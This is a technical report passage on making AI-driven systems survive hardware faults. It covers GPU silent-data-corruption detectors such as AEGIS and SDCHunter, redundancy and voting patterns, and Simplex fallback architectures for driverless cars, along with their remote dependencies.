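Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion individual products, while the row check needs only 17 million, plus some additions. The check's real overhead is proportionally larger because the GPU also has to read and store the numbers.

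The check misses two errors in the same row that cancel out. It also misses a weight in B that was wrong before the check began, since both calculations use the same wrong weight. It works only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication. Altenbernd and colleagues note that non-linear steps often have no comparable rule.

### Why rounding causes false alarms

With whole numbers, the two sums match exactly. With bfloat16 they often differ even when nothing is broken, because between 256 and 512 this format can store only even numbers. If a row of the product should be 257 and 261, the chip stores 256 and 260, which add up to 516. The other calculation gives 518 if it keeps more digits.

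In a row of 4,096 such entries, each is off by up to 1. If these errors are independent, the sums typically differ by about 37. An alarm threshold of 37 would reject almost a third of all healthy rows. A threshold of 148 would reject only one in 16,000, but a GPU that checked a million rows a second would still raise about 60 false alarms each second. This threshold would also usually miss the change from 22 to 86 in the example, which altered the sum by only 64.

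Even a much better check can produce mostly false alarms, because real corruption is rare. If a car checks 30 frames a second and the check wrongly rejects one frame in a million, the car gets a false alarm about every nine hours of driving. At ByteDance's average rate, silent corruption would occur about once every two million hours, so false alarms would outnumber real ones by roughly 200,000 to one.

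The car should therefore respond to a first alarm by discarding the frame or repeating the calculation, and leave the road only if the error persists. The software should also count the alarms for each chip, because a defective GPU causes repeated alarms, whereas random false alarms are spread over the whole fleet.

### AEGIS: sensing first, confirming later

AEGIS, which detected the 18 incidents at ByteDance, separates sensing from confirmation in this way. Lei and colleagues built it into the company's software for training language models.

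1. **Sensing.** Immediately after a selected matrix multiplication, AEGIS compares the two checksums. If they differ by more than a threshold, it treats the result as suspicious.
2. **Saving the evidence.** AEGIS can't keep whole matrices because GPU memory is nearly full. For most operations it saves only the input row with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the result. The weights are still in memory.
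3. **Waiting for idle time.** During training, a GPU regularly has to wait for data from other GPUs. AEGIS uses these gaps for confirmation and reserves a little time at the end of each training step for whatever is left.
4. **Replay.** The GPU repeats the saved part of the calculation. If the new result isn't identical to the old one in every bit, AEGIS reports an error, and the operator can remove the GPU and restart from the last checkpoint.

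The checksums work despite low precision because the matrix units in modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS takes its sums before this rounding. In a test with injected errors about as large as the remaining rounding noise, the 32-bit checksums caught 98% of the errors and the bfloat16 checksums caught none. Errors had to be about 10,000 times larger before the bfloat16 checksums caught them all.

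AEGIS adjusts its threshold during training. It might double the threshold after a suspicious result, and it lowers the threshold after a period without one. This limits the amount of replay, but small errors could go undetected just after a larger one.

AEGIS also compares results that training already computes twice. To save memory, training software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each version, and any difference between the fingerprints means an error. This method needs no threshold, covers more kinds of operation than the checksums, and found 12 of the 18 incidents. The checksums and related warnings found the other six.

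AEGIS slowed training by 2.35% on average with every checksum switched on. In production, the company checked only a sample of the multiplications, which reduced the slowdown to 0.86%, still equivalent to losing the work of 86 GPUs on a 10,000-GPU job.

Sampling works well for finding defective devices but would let most individual errors through. If AEGIS checked one multiplication in ten, it would miss 90% of single errors. But if a defective GPU made 22 errors, the chance of catching at least one would be 90%. Catching one is usually enough during training, because the operator can return to a checkpoint from before the errors.

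Lei and colleagues looked for errors that AEGIS had missed by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error had occurred outside the main layers of the model, where AEGIS had no checks. These methods can also overlook rare errors, so a detection rate of 13 out of 14 defective GPUs may overstate how many AEGIS finds.

AEGIS may also miss defects that give the same wrong answer twice, because it seems to repeat a suspicious calculation on the same GPU. All the incidents Lei and colleagues observed were irregular, but a method that relies on differences between two runs would tend to find irregular defects. Zheng and colleagues, who compared GPUs with one another, found some that erred in every run.

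AEGIS also issued 21 weaker warnings when a GPU's checksum differences were far outside the range of its neighbours'. Eleven were about GPUs that proved faulty. Another six were about a single GPU that kept looking suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three were probably false alarms, because they occurred when a model was just starting training and unusual numbers are expected.

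### What 23 defective GPUs revealed

Testing GPUs before deployment isn't enough. Of the defects in the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, only a quarter appeared in that testing, another quarter in the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them more often over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that intensive use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of some circuits.

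The percentages are rough because they come from 23 devices, and a car computer that runs for an hour a day may age differently. Still, testing a safety-critical GPU only at the factory would be hard to justify.

The errors also depended on the data. Some GPUs failed on input numbers of any size, while another failed only within certain ranges. On one GPU, the wrong results differed from the correct ones by less than a thousandth. Other errors looked like software bugs. In one case, a corrupted count later stopped the program with an error about mismatched matrix sizes, which led engineers to search the code.

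#### SDCHunter's replay of the exact workload

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best way to test a suspect GPU is to rerun the work it was doing when the problem appeared. Their system, SDCHunter, goes back to the last checkpoint and runs the same model on the same data.

SDCHunter first divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model, and gives both halves the same data. If all the GPUs are healthy, the two halves produce identical bits. SDCHunter compares fingerprints at the points where one group of GPUs passes its results to the next. If the halves disagree and there is no majority, it runs another copy on spare machines to determine which is wrong. This takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the main job can resume within an hour without the suspect machines.

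The suspect group then repeats the faulty step alongside a healthy group, while SDCHunter compares their results layer by layer. It traces the first difference to the defective GPU. The search takes less than an hour and doesn't delay the training job.

Checking in such detail all the time would be far too slow. Computing a fingerprint after every operation made training almost eight times slower. Detailed monitoring also changed the errors themselves, making two GPUs fail less often.

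The replay works only if healthy GPUs always produce the same bits. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the order of additions and the order in which GPUs exchange data. According to Zheng and colleagues, this changes training speed by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%.

SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production, but it traces the source of a problem only after something has visibly gone wrong. AEGIS checks for problems that nobody has noticed.

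### Why the figures for standard diagnostics differ

Three papers from ByteDance report how well standard tests find GPUs that silently corrupt data:

| Study | Test | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Nvidia's extended diagnostics | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostics | 25% (2 of 8) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
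| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for revealing inputs | 37.5% |

Lei and colleagues also cite the 70%, although their own experiment found only 25%. Zheng and colleagues say that standard tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs, which fits their table, where the best of the three tests missed 62.5%.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which GPUs the researchers tested. Lei and colleagues explain that their eight GPUs had passed strict stress tests before entering service. Suppose a company buys 100 defective GPUs and a test finds 70. The other 30 go into service. Running the same test on those 30 later will find very few, because they already passed it once. It will find some because the errors are irregular and the defects get worse with age.

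Zheng and colleagues explain their figures differently, emphasising that generic tests don't reproduce the operations and data that trigger the errors. Their collection also includes GPUs that fail extremely rarely, which a test of fixed length can't be expected to find. Both effects would lower the result.

The matter can't be fully settled, because Wan and colleagues don't say how many GPUs their 70% is based on or how they arrived at it. The sample of eight is also so small that finding two of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

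SDCHunter's score of 100% in the same comparison also calls for caution. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report there are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of 40 GPUs. SDCHunter had already found 40, so it may have been tested on the same ones. When the researchers injected artificial errors instead, SDCHunter caught 91%.

A detector that works well on one type of hardware may not work as well on another. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious patterns in program crashes, outperforms Meta's test-based methods by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues tried that approach on GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the defective ones, fewer than any of the offline tests found.

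For a GPU that has already passed its acceptance tests, it is more realistic to start by assuming that repeating standard diagnostics will find about 30% of the remaining defects, rather than 70%. The real workload will be a better test.

### From training to operation

An AI system in operation has no loss curve, the record of a model's errors that engineers watch during training. This is less of a handicap than it seems, because watching the loss and related totals found only a quarter of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also describe such totals as noisy and easily diluted across millions of operations.

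Checking is easier in one respect once the system is in operation, because the weights stay fixed between updates. The system can regularly compare a fingerprint of the weights with the original, which detects any change without false alarms from rounding. It can also rerun a stored test prompt, since the correct answer stays the same until the next update.

Because the weights are fixed, engineers can also improve the matrix checksum by calculating the row sums of each weight matrix once, on a healthy machine, and storing them. The check then catches damaged weights as well as calculation errors. Storing the sums also keeps the check fast when a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At that stage, the model may multiply only one row of numbers by a huge weight matrix, and adding up all the weights each time would take about as much work as the multiplication.

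AEGIS detected 12 of the 18 incidents by comparing intermediate results that were already being calculated twice. A model in service normally calculates them only once, so a designer who wants this protection has to add a second calculation, perhaps only of the queries and keys.

Replay, as in SDCHunter, helps find the faulty device after an incident, provided the system has saved the input, the model version and the random seed. Replay is harder on a hosted service because it processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of additions and therefore the last digits of a result. Engineers have to fix that order before they can treat every difference as an error. Comparing two servers is then straightforward and can complement the monitoring of answer quality.

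A checkpoint cannot undo an answer somebody has already used. A check run in idle time may finish too late, so the system has to hold back the output until the check is finished or accept that some wrong outputs will get through. A hospital can easily wait another second for an image classifier. A chatbot that displays each word immediately would have to delay its text slightly, and a car has to fit any repeated computation into its fault-tolerant time interval.

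When outputs can still be corrected, slow checks are still useful if the system records which device produced each result. If a hospital processes 400 scans a day on a GPU that it tests daily, and a test fails, clinicians can reread the scans processed since the last successful test, up to 400 of them. A passed test doesn't guarantee that all earlier results were right, so it makes sense to go back further when the defect is intermittent.

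A steering command can't be recalled in this way, so a car needs checks that run on every command before it reaches the steering or brakes, preferably on hardware that doesn't share the faults of the car's GPU. Sampled checksums and daily tests can identify a GPU that needs replacing, but they can't protect the car from the next wrong command.

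## Choosing an architecture that survives the failure

When a check reports that a car's GPU has failed, another component has to steer and brake. The architecture determines which component that is, what it shares with the failed one, and how control passes between them. Most designs combine some of the six patterns in the table. A channel here means everything that turns an input into an output: processor, memory, software and sometimes sensors. The table's entries for crashes, late outputs and silent corruption apply when the fault affects only one channel.

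| Pattern | Crash | Late output | Silent corruption | Shared software bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels that compare | Stops | Stops | Stops | Lets the wrong output through |
| Three channels that vote | Continues | Continues, if the voter enforces a deadline | Outvotes the wrong channel | Lets the wrong output through |
| Standby that takes over | Continues after a gap | Continues after a gap, if a monitor checks deadlines | No protection without a separate check | The standby fails too |
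| Main channel with independent checker | Stops | Stops | Blocks outputs that break a rule | Blocks outputs that break a rule, if the checker's software differs |
| Simplex architecture | Continues on the fallback, if it has separate hardware | Continues on the fallback | Switches if a command threatens safety | Switches if a command threatens safety |
| Dissimilar fallback with its own sensors and power | Continues with less function, even after a power failure | Continues with less function | Needs a check to trigger it | Continues, unless the fallback has the same bug |

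### Two channels that compare results

This pattern applies the principle of lockstep cores to two complete computers. Both computers receive the same input and calculate separately. A comparator passes on a result only if both results arrive in time and agree. Otherwise the system stops.

The pair stops if either channel fails. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the pair stops about once in 5,000 hours. That is acceptable for a medical image classifier but not, on its own, for a car on a motorway.

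Both computers have to work on the same input. If one has processed camera frame 100 and the other frame 101, their lists of objects can differ even though nothing is broken. But if the shared camera picture freezes, both computers will still agree, so comparing their outputs won't reveal the fault. A comparator stuck at "equal" is just as hard to notice, so the system should occasionally feed it two different values and confirm that it raises an alarm.

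### Three channels that vote

With three channels, a voter can pass on the result that at least two of them share. For measurements, it can take the middle value. If the channels put the car ahead at 31.9, 32.1 and 80.0 metres, the voter uses 32.1. After one channel fails, the system continues as a comparing pair, which has to stop after a second failure.

Let *R* be the probability that one channel works for the whole trip, and suppose that the channels fail independently. All three work with probability *R*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), since any of the three can be the failed one. The system needs at least two, so its reliability is

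*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³

For *R* = 0.99, this gives 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 1% to 0.03%. For *R* = 0.4, it gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than the 0.4 of a single channel. The break-even point is *R* = 0.5.

Even good channels reach that point eventually if nobody repairs them. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* give the usual formula for reliability after *t* hours at a constant failure rate λ, *R* = e^(−λ*t*). At a rate of 10^−4 per hour, *R* is 0.99 after 100 hours, 0.5 after about 6,900 and 0.4 after about 9,200. A single channel lasts 10,000 hours on average and the voting trio only 8,333. Voting therefore helps on trips that are short compared with the life of a channel, provided someone repairs a failed channel before the next trip.

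Every result passes through the voter, so if the voter fails, the system fails. If the voter also works with probability 0.99, the system's reliability is 0.99 × 0.9997 = 0.9897, slightly below the 0.99 of one channel without a voter. Designers can keep the voter very simple, or give each brake its own voter so that a failed voter disables only that brake.

### A standby that takes over

In this pattern only one channel controls the system at a time, while a second one waits.

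1. The main channel sends heartbeats and regular copies of its internal state, such as the speeds of the vehicles it is tracking.
2. A monitor notices that heartbeats or outputs are late or missing.
3. The monitor disconnects the main channel from the steering and brakes.
4. The standby loads the last saved state and starts to send commands.

Designers sometimes overlook the third step. Without it, a main channel that was only slow can recover and send commands at the same time as the standby.

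A standby can take over very quickly if it has little state to restore. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which a partner unit starts a fallback function when the first unit fails. Detecting the failure, starting the fallback and restoring the state took less than five milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h would move 17 centimetres. But the controller had only 256 bits of internal state. Loading 10 gigabytes of AI model weights at 5 gigabytes per second would take two seconds, during which the car would travel 67 metres. A car's standby would therefore have to keep the model loaded and process every frame, which uses up most of the computing power the pattern was meant to save. Many data-centre services, however, can tolerate a gap of a few seconds.

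A standby is weakest against silent corruption, because the corrupted main channel keeps sending heartbeats and may even copy its wrong state to the standby. The standby may also have failed weeks before anyone needs it, so it needs its own heartbeats and self-tests.

### When both channels fail together

Two channels protect a system much less than their individual failure rates suggest if one cause can disable both. Suppose each fails at a rate of 10^−4 per hour, and 2% of those failures come from shared causes. The chance of losing both channels in a given hour has two parts:

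shared causes: 0.02 × 10^−4 = 2 × 10^−6

independent double failures: (0.98 × 10^−4)² ≈ 10^−8

Shared causes are about 200 times as likely to disable the pair as two independent failures in the same hour. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, shared causes would disable a pair every five days, and independent failures would do so about once in three years.

A third identical channel would make independent failures even rarer but leave the 2 × 10^−6 from common causes unchanged. Halving the share of common causes would cut the total almost in half. The 2% is an assumption, and a designer has to justify a figure for the actual system, but common causes dominate unless their share is below roughly 0.01%.

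Independent failures matter more when one of them can go undetected. The chance that both channels fail independently grows with the square of the time since the last test, while the chance of a shared failure grows in proportion to that time. The two chances are equal after 208 hours, or about seven months at an hour's driving a day, so testing the backup at every start is enough to keep independent failures a minor concern.

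Power, cooling, clocks, network switches and water can all disable two channels at once. A software bug can do so even when the channels are in different buildings, because every copy contains it. In December 2014, a hidden software fault shut down the primary flight-data server of NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. The standby server ran identical software and shut down as well, which disrupted up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after the same fault shut down its backup navigation unit and then its main one.

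*GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which such software faults are the main concern for common-cause failure. The established defence there is design diversity, meaning that the channels use different designs.

### Identical and dissimilar models

Three identical copies of a neural network produce the same output for the same image, apart from rounding. If the model misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, all three outputs will show an empty road, and voting won't catch the error. The formula for independent channels doesn't apply, because the three errors have the same cause. Identical copies are easy to compare, though, since healthy ones should agree almost exactly.

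Dissimilar models, with different designs, training data or sensors, make fewer mistakes in common. How many fewer depends on whether the same scenes are hard for them. Suppose each scene contains one pedestrian, 1% of scenes are hard, and each of two models misses the pedestrian in 10% of the hard scenes and none of the others. Even if the models have no fault in common and fail independently within the hard scenes, both miss the pedestrian in 1% of those scenes, or one in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall miss rates of one in 1,000.

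Voting may not help in the hardest scenes either. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority answer is correct 35.2% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to expect that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will together fail only once in 100 million. They see no feasible way to prove that the failures are independent. Some situations are hard to interpret, and developers seem to keep finding more of them. In San Francisco, for instance, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise self-driving car, a scene that probably wasn't in any model's training data.

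Conventional software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post on running several independently written versions of a program, argues that even small correlations between the versions' faults remove much of the expected benefit. The remaining improvement may not justify the cost compared with other forms of fault tolerance.

Dissimilar models still have practical value. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combined perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. A second model can also catch mistakes before a cruder emergency system has to act. It seems right to credit dissimilar models with better everyday performance, but not to multiply their failure rates in a safety case.

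Combining the outputs is harder than with identical copies. If one model places a pedestrian at 20.0 metres and another at 20.6, the comparator needs a tolerance, which trades missed errors against false alarms, as in a matrix checksum. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path.

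### A main channel with an independent checker

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. The fast one is too complex to verify, so a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The component then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program is wrong or exceeds its time limit, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

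The checks don't depend on how the fast program works, so they also apply to a neural network or a person doing the sorting. But they still need a working platform, and if all these programs run on one computer, a crash stops them together.

Few AI outputs are as easy to check as a sorted list. A drone's position comes close, because a conventional navigation system can monitor whether the drone stays within its permitted area. A planned path for a car is harder to check because the checker needs information about what is on the road. If it relies on the main channel's list of objects and that list omits a pedestrian, it will approve a path that would hit the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several proposed safety monitors for depending on the main system's perception in this way. The checker therefore needs its own perception and preferably its own sensors.

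The checker has no replacement for an output it rejects, so a moving car also needs a safe alternative that serves the same role as the slow sorting program.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture provides that alternative. Researchers usually credit it to Sha (2001), whose article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" questioned the common belief that diverse software is automatically robust and proposed using a simple component to keep a complex one within safe limits. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

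A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple trusted fallback, and a decision module that chooses between them. A steering command often can't be judged right or wrong by itself, so the decision module checks whether the fallback could still make the system safe after the command. If so, it allows the command, even if it isn't the best one.

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h, needs 28.3 metres to stop, including the distance it covers in the 0.3 seconds needed to detect a failure and switch. It is 30 metres from a stationary lorry, and the complex controller proposes to keep the same speed for another tenth of a second. This would leave 28.6 metres, so the decision module accepts. A tenth of a second later, the same proposal would leave only 27.2 metres, so the decision module rejects it and lets the fallback brake.

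This calculation has to include the 0.3 seconds. If the decision module allowed only for the braking distance of 24.1 metres, the car could get so close to the lorry that the fallback would act too late if the main computer crashed at that moment.

The weak points are the accuracy of this calculation and everything the fallback shares with the complex controller.

#### Why a backup on the same chip fails with it

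Suppose all three parts run as programs on one chip. If the learned controller proposes a dangerous command, the decision module can reject it and the fallback can brake. But if the chip crashes, the controller and decision module stop, and the fallback cannot run. If the chip fails at a rate of 10^−4 per hour, the car loses both controllers at that same rate, which is 50 times the 2 × 10^−6 per hour calculated earlier for separate channels.

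A partial failure can have the same result. The complex controller may take so much processor time that the fallback misses its deadlines, or an operating system fault may corrupt the memory of both. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) points out that even formally verified protection at the application level remains exposed to errors in the operating system, middleware and microprocessor. It presents a combined hardware and software design that covers these layers too. In tests, the design kept an upright pendulum under control despite faults injected into the controller software and the operating system.

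Sha also proposed building the trusted part into an FPGA, where operating system faults can't affect it. But an FPGA on the same circuit board as the main processor can still lose power with it.

#### Where the other parts must sit

| Part | Where it belongs | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | On its own processor and memory | It crashes or slows down with the main computer |
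| Decision module | On the fallback's processor or a third one, with its own clock | Nothing triggers the switch after a crash |
| Switch | Directly before the steering and brakes, with no other route for the main computer's commands | A faulty main computer keeps sending commands |
| Power supply | Separate for the fallback, decision module, switch and enough of the brakes to stop | A short circuit in the main computer disables everything |
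| Fallback's sensor data | On a connection that bypasses the main computer | The fallback works but receives no data |

The switch should select the fallback unless the decision module keeps confirming that the main channel is acceptable. Control then passes to the fallback if a wire breaks or the decision module fails. If the switch instead waited for an explicit alarm, a failed decision module would leave the main computer in control without supervision.

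A fallback drawn as a separate box in an architecture diagram may still depend on parts it shares with the main system. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says a safety case for a Simplex design must analyse shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. The safety case must also show that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

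### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777's flight control system combines hardware redundancy with a simpler fallback. Sha's description of it draws on a 1995 paper by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh. The hardware has "triple-triple redundancy", with three computing channels that each contain three lanes.

The aircraft also has two sets of control software. The normal controller, which Boeing developed for the 777, is much more complex than the secondary one and gives optimised control in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by the time of Sha's paper. Sha regards these older laws as the simple component because engineers understand them well. He says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

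The redundant hardware protects against broken electronics, and the older control laws protect against mistakes in the new laws, so neither measure could replace the other. A simple fallback can still be capable, since the 747 laws can fly an airliner. A driverless car has no equivalent yet. Its fallback has to recognise what is on the road, which is much harder than stabilising an aircraft with well-understood equations.

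### A dissimilar fallback with its own sensors and power

If the main computer, the cameras and their power supply fail together, a fallback needs its own version of each. For a car, this could be a radar, a small controller with conventional software, a reserve battery and a separate connection to the brakes. The radar and controller run all the time. When the main channel's messages stop or a check rejects them, a switch passes control to the small controller, which holds the lane for as long as it can and brakes to a stop without using a map, a neural network or a data connection.

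Its weak point is its limited view. Automatic emergency braking, which works similarly, is somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which it didn't work at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A fallback that can only brake also can't leave a motorway lane. If the planned response includes leaving the lane, the fallback needs enough sensors to check the next lane.

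Different equipment can still fail for the same reason. Heavy snow can cover a camera and a radar at the same time, and a workshop can miscalibrate both in one visit. Designers also have to avoid sending the radar data through the main computer, which may save a cable but makes the fallback depend on the computer it is supposed to replace.

### Synergistic Simplex and other recent extensions

A crude fallback tends to intervene too often. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues try to reduce these interventions without losing the fallback's guarantees.

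The starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer finds obstacles in lidar data with a geometric method that involves no machine learning. The method is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee determines a maximum safe speed. For example, if the lowest obstacle that matters is always detectable from 40 metres, a car with the 0.3-second delay mentioned earlier and braking of 4 m/s² can drive at up to 60 km/h.

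Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for any nearby obstacle that the main system missed, even one in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex adds two connections:

- The learned system tells the safety layer where the lanes are. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores others.
- The safety layer tells the learned system about an obstacle it missed and lets it plan a new path. If the new path also fails the safety check, the safety layer brakes.

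Bansal and colleagues tested the first connection in the driving simulator CARLA. They made the learned system miss obstacles by replaying actions it had recorded on an empty road, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario:

| | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
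| Obstacle near the lane: runs with a collision | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten runs without a collision are weaker evidence, since they are compatible with a collision risk of up to 26%. The case for safety rests mainly on the mathematical proof, which assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles don't move.

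The learned driving system in CARLA couldn't accept instructions about obstacles, so the researchers tested the second connection in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, mostly because it sometimes changed lanes before reaching the braking zone. The researchers never tested the two connections together.

The experiments did not include hardware faults, which could make the lane information harmful. The proof covers a missed obstacle when the lane information is correct. In the CARLA tests, the same neural network produced both the obstacle detections and the lane information, so a fault in the GPU running it could corrupt both.

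Bansal and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let *f*₁ be the probability that wrong lane information causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the probability that an unprotected missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that wrong lane information misleads the safety layer. When both outputs are wrong, the probability of failure is

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ for the learned system alone,
- *f*₁ for Perception Simplex,
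- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. The researchers accept the higher risk because neither design guarantees safety in this case. For a car whose platform may fail, it would be sensible to ignore the lane information as soon as it is late or any check suggests the GPU may be unreliable. The system would then behave like Perception Simplex and stop more often.

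A system can also reduce unnecessary interventions by having several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a small delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The decision module predicts where a command would take the robot and accepts the command if at least one fallback could recover from there. It returns control to the learned controller only when the robot is well inside the safe region, which prevents rapid switching between controllers. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, and the designer has to plan for the worst case.

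The decision module can only prevent the kinds of harm it tests for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe at that moment but would spoil its mission, for example by skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. In 108 runs, a standard Simplex design detected none of these problems, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, no more often than without any protection. A module that predicted each command's effect on the whole mission detected 59% and raised the success rate to 73%. A simpler check of the current state detected 41%, usually too late to improve the success rate.

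Some researchers now want to use the same structure around much larger models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use language and vision models. Their paper is a research agenda, so no results yet show how well the layer works.

### Do the switch and fallback cause more failures than they prevent?

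Every added part can fail. A switch can get stuck, a checker can reject a good command, and a fallback can brake when nothing is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the checks and the responses add complexity and may introduce new hazards. This objection to adding parts is correct for some designs.

Suppose a car's main channel fails at a rate of 10^−4 per hour and every such failure causes harm if there is no fallback. A fallback that works 99% of the time reduces the rate of harm to 10^−6 per hour, and common-cause failures might add 2 × 10^−6. But the earlier check that wrongly rejected one camera frame in a million gave a false alarm about every nine hours. If each false alarm led to an emergency stop, and one stop in 1,000 caused a collision, false alarms alone would cause harm at 1.1 × 10^−4 per hour, making the car slightly less safe than it would be without the fallback.

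With these numbers, the fallback is worth having only if it makes fewer than about one unnecessary emergency stop in ten hours. At one in 10,000 hours, unnecessary stops add only 10^−7 per hour to the risk, and the fallback makes the car about 30 times safer. A designer can get much closer to that rate by repeating a suspicious calculation before switching to the fallback.

Sha answers the objection by arguing that the added parts can be simple enough to verify even though the AI can't be. He requires proof that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designer has listed. A decision module that itself contains a large neural network would lose most of this advantage.

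Nuclear power stations also have a layer that acts before an emergency shutdown is needed, which keeps these disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that corrects the plant when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. In a car, the equivalent would be a second AI system that slows the car early, backed by a simple emergency brake that seldom has to operate.

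## Preparing for the loss of network, cloud and remote staff

A second computer, a reserve battery and a simple emergency brake protect a car from onboard failures. Many driverless cars also depend on a mobile network, servers in a data centre and remote staff who monitor the fleet. If one of these becomes unavailable, a car can stop in traffic even though all its onboard equipment still works. Other cars may stop at the same time because the whole fleet shares the same servers and staff.

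### Finding the remote dependences

The designer finds remote dependencies by listing every message that enters or leaves the machine and working out what the software does if that message never arrives. BSI's *Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* divides remote support into monitoring, where staff only watch, assistance, where they give the vehicle information, and driving, where a remote driver briefly takes over. A car usually needs several other things from outside.

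| What the car gets from outside | What it must do without it |
|---|---|
| Remote driving | Use its own fallback, and avoid places that only a remote driver could get it out of |
| Remote assistance, such as confirming a choice | Take the more cautious option itself after a time limit |
| Remote monitoring | Park within a set time |
| Map changes and road closures | Use the stored copy until it expires, then park |
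| Permission to operate, such as a login | Keep the old permission until it has parked |
| New trips | Finish the current trip and wait |
| The passenger's emergency call | Connect by a second route, such as the public emergency number |

The login is easy to forget because it works every day and nobody thinks of it as part of driving. Engineers can find many such hidden dependencies by blocking the connection on a closed track and seeing what stops working.

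A connection can also partly fail. The car's modem may have a full signal while the server isn't responding, so the car should check for useful replies from the service itself.

Remote help also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop. If it asks for help 100 metres before a junction, it has 3.7 seconds before it must start braking. A remote operator has to look at the camera images first and will rarely answer by then. The car will usually have to stop and wait, so the designer needs to decide where it may wait and for how long.

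Some dependences on remote staff come from the law. The *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chinese guidance translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, require trained safety staff on board passenger vehicles but let driverless taxis use remote monitoring instead. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a legal tracker whose compiler used language models and warns that it isn't authoritative, Shanghai's local rules of October 2026 go further and require one remote safety officer per car, or one for up to three cars with special approval.

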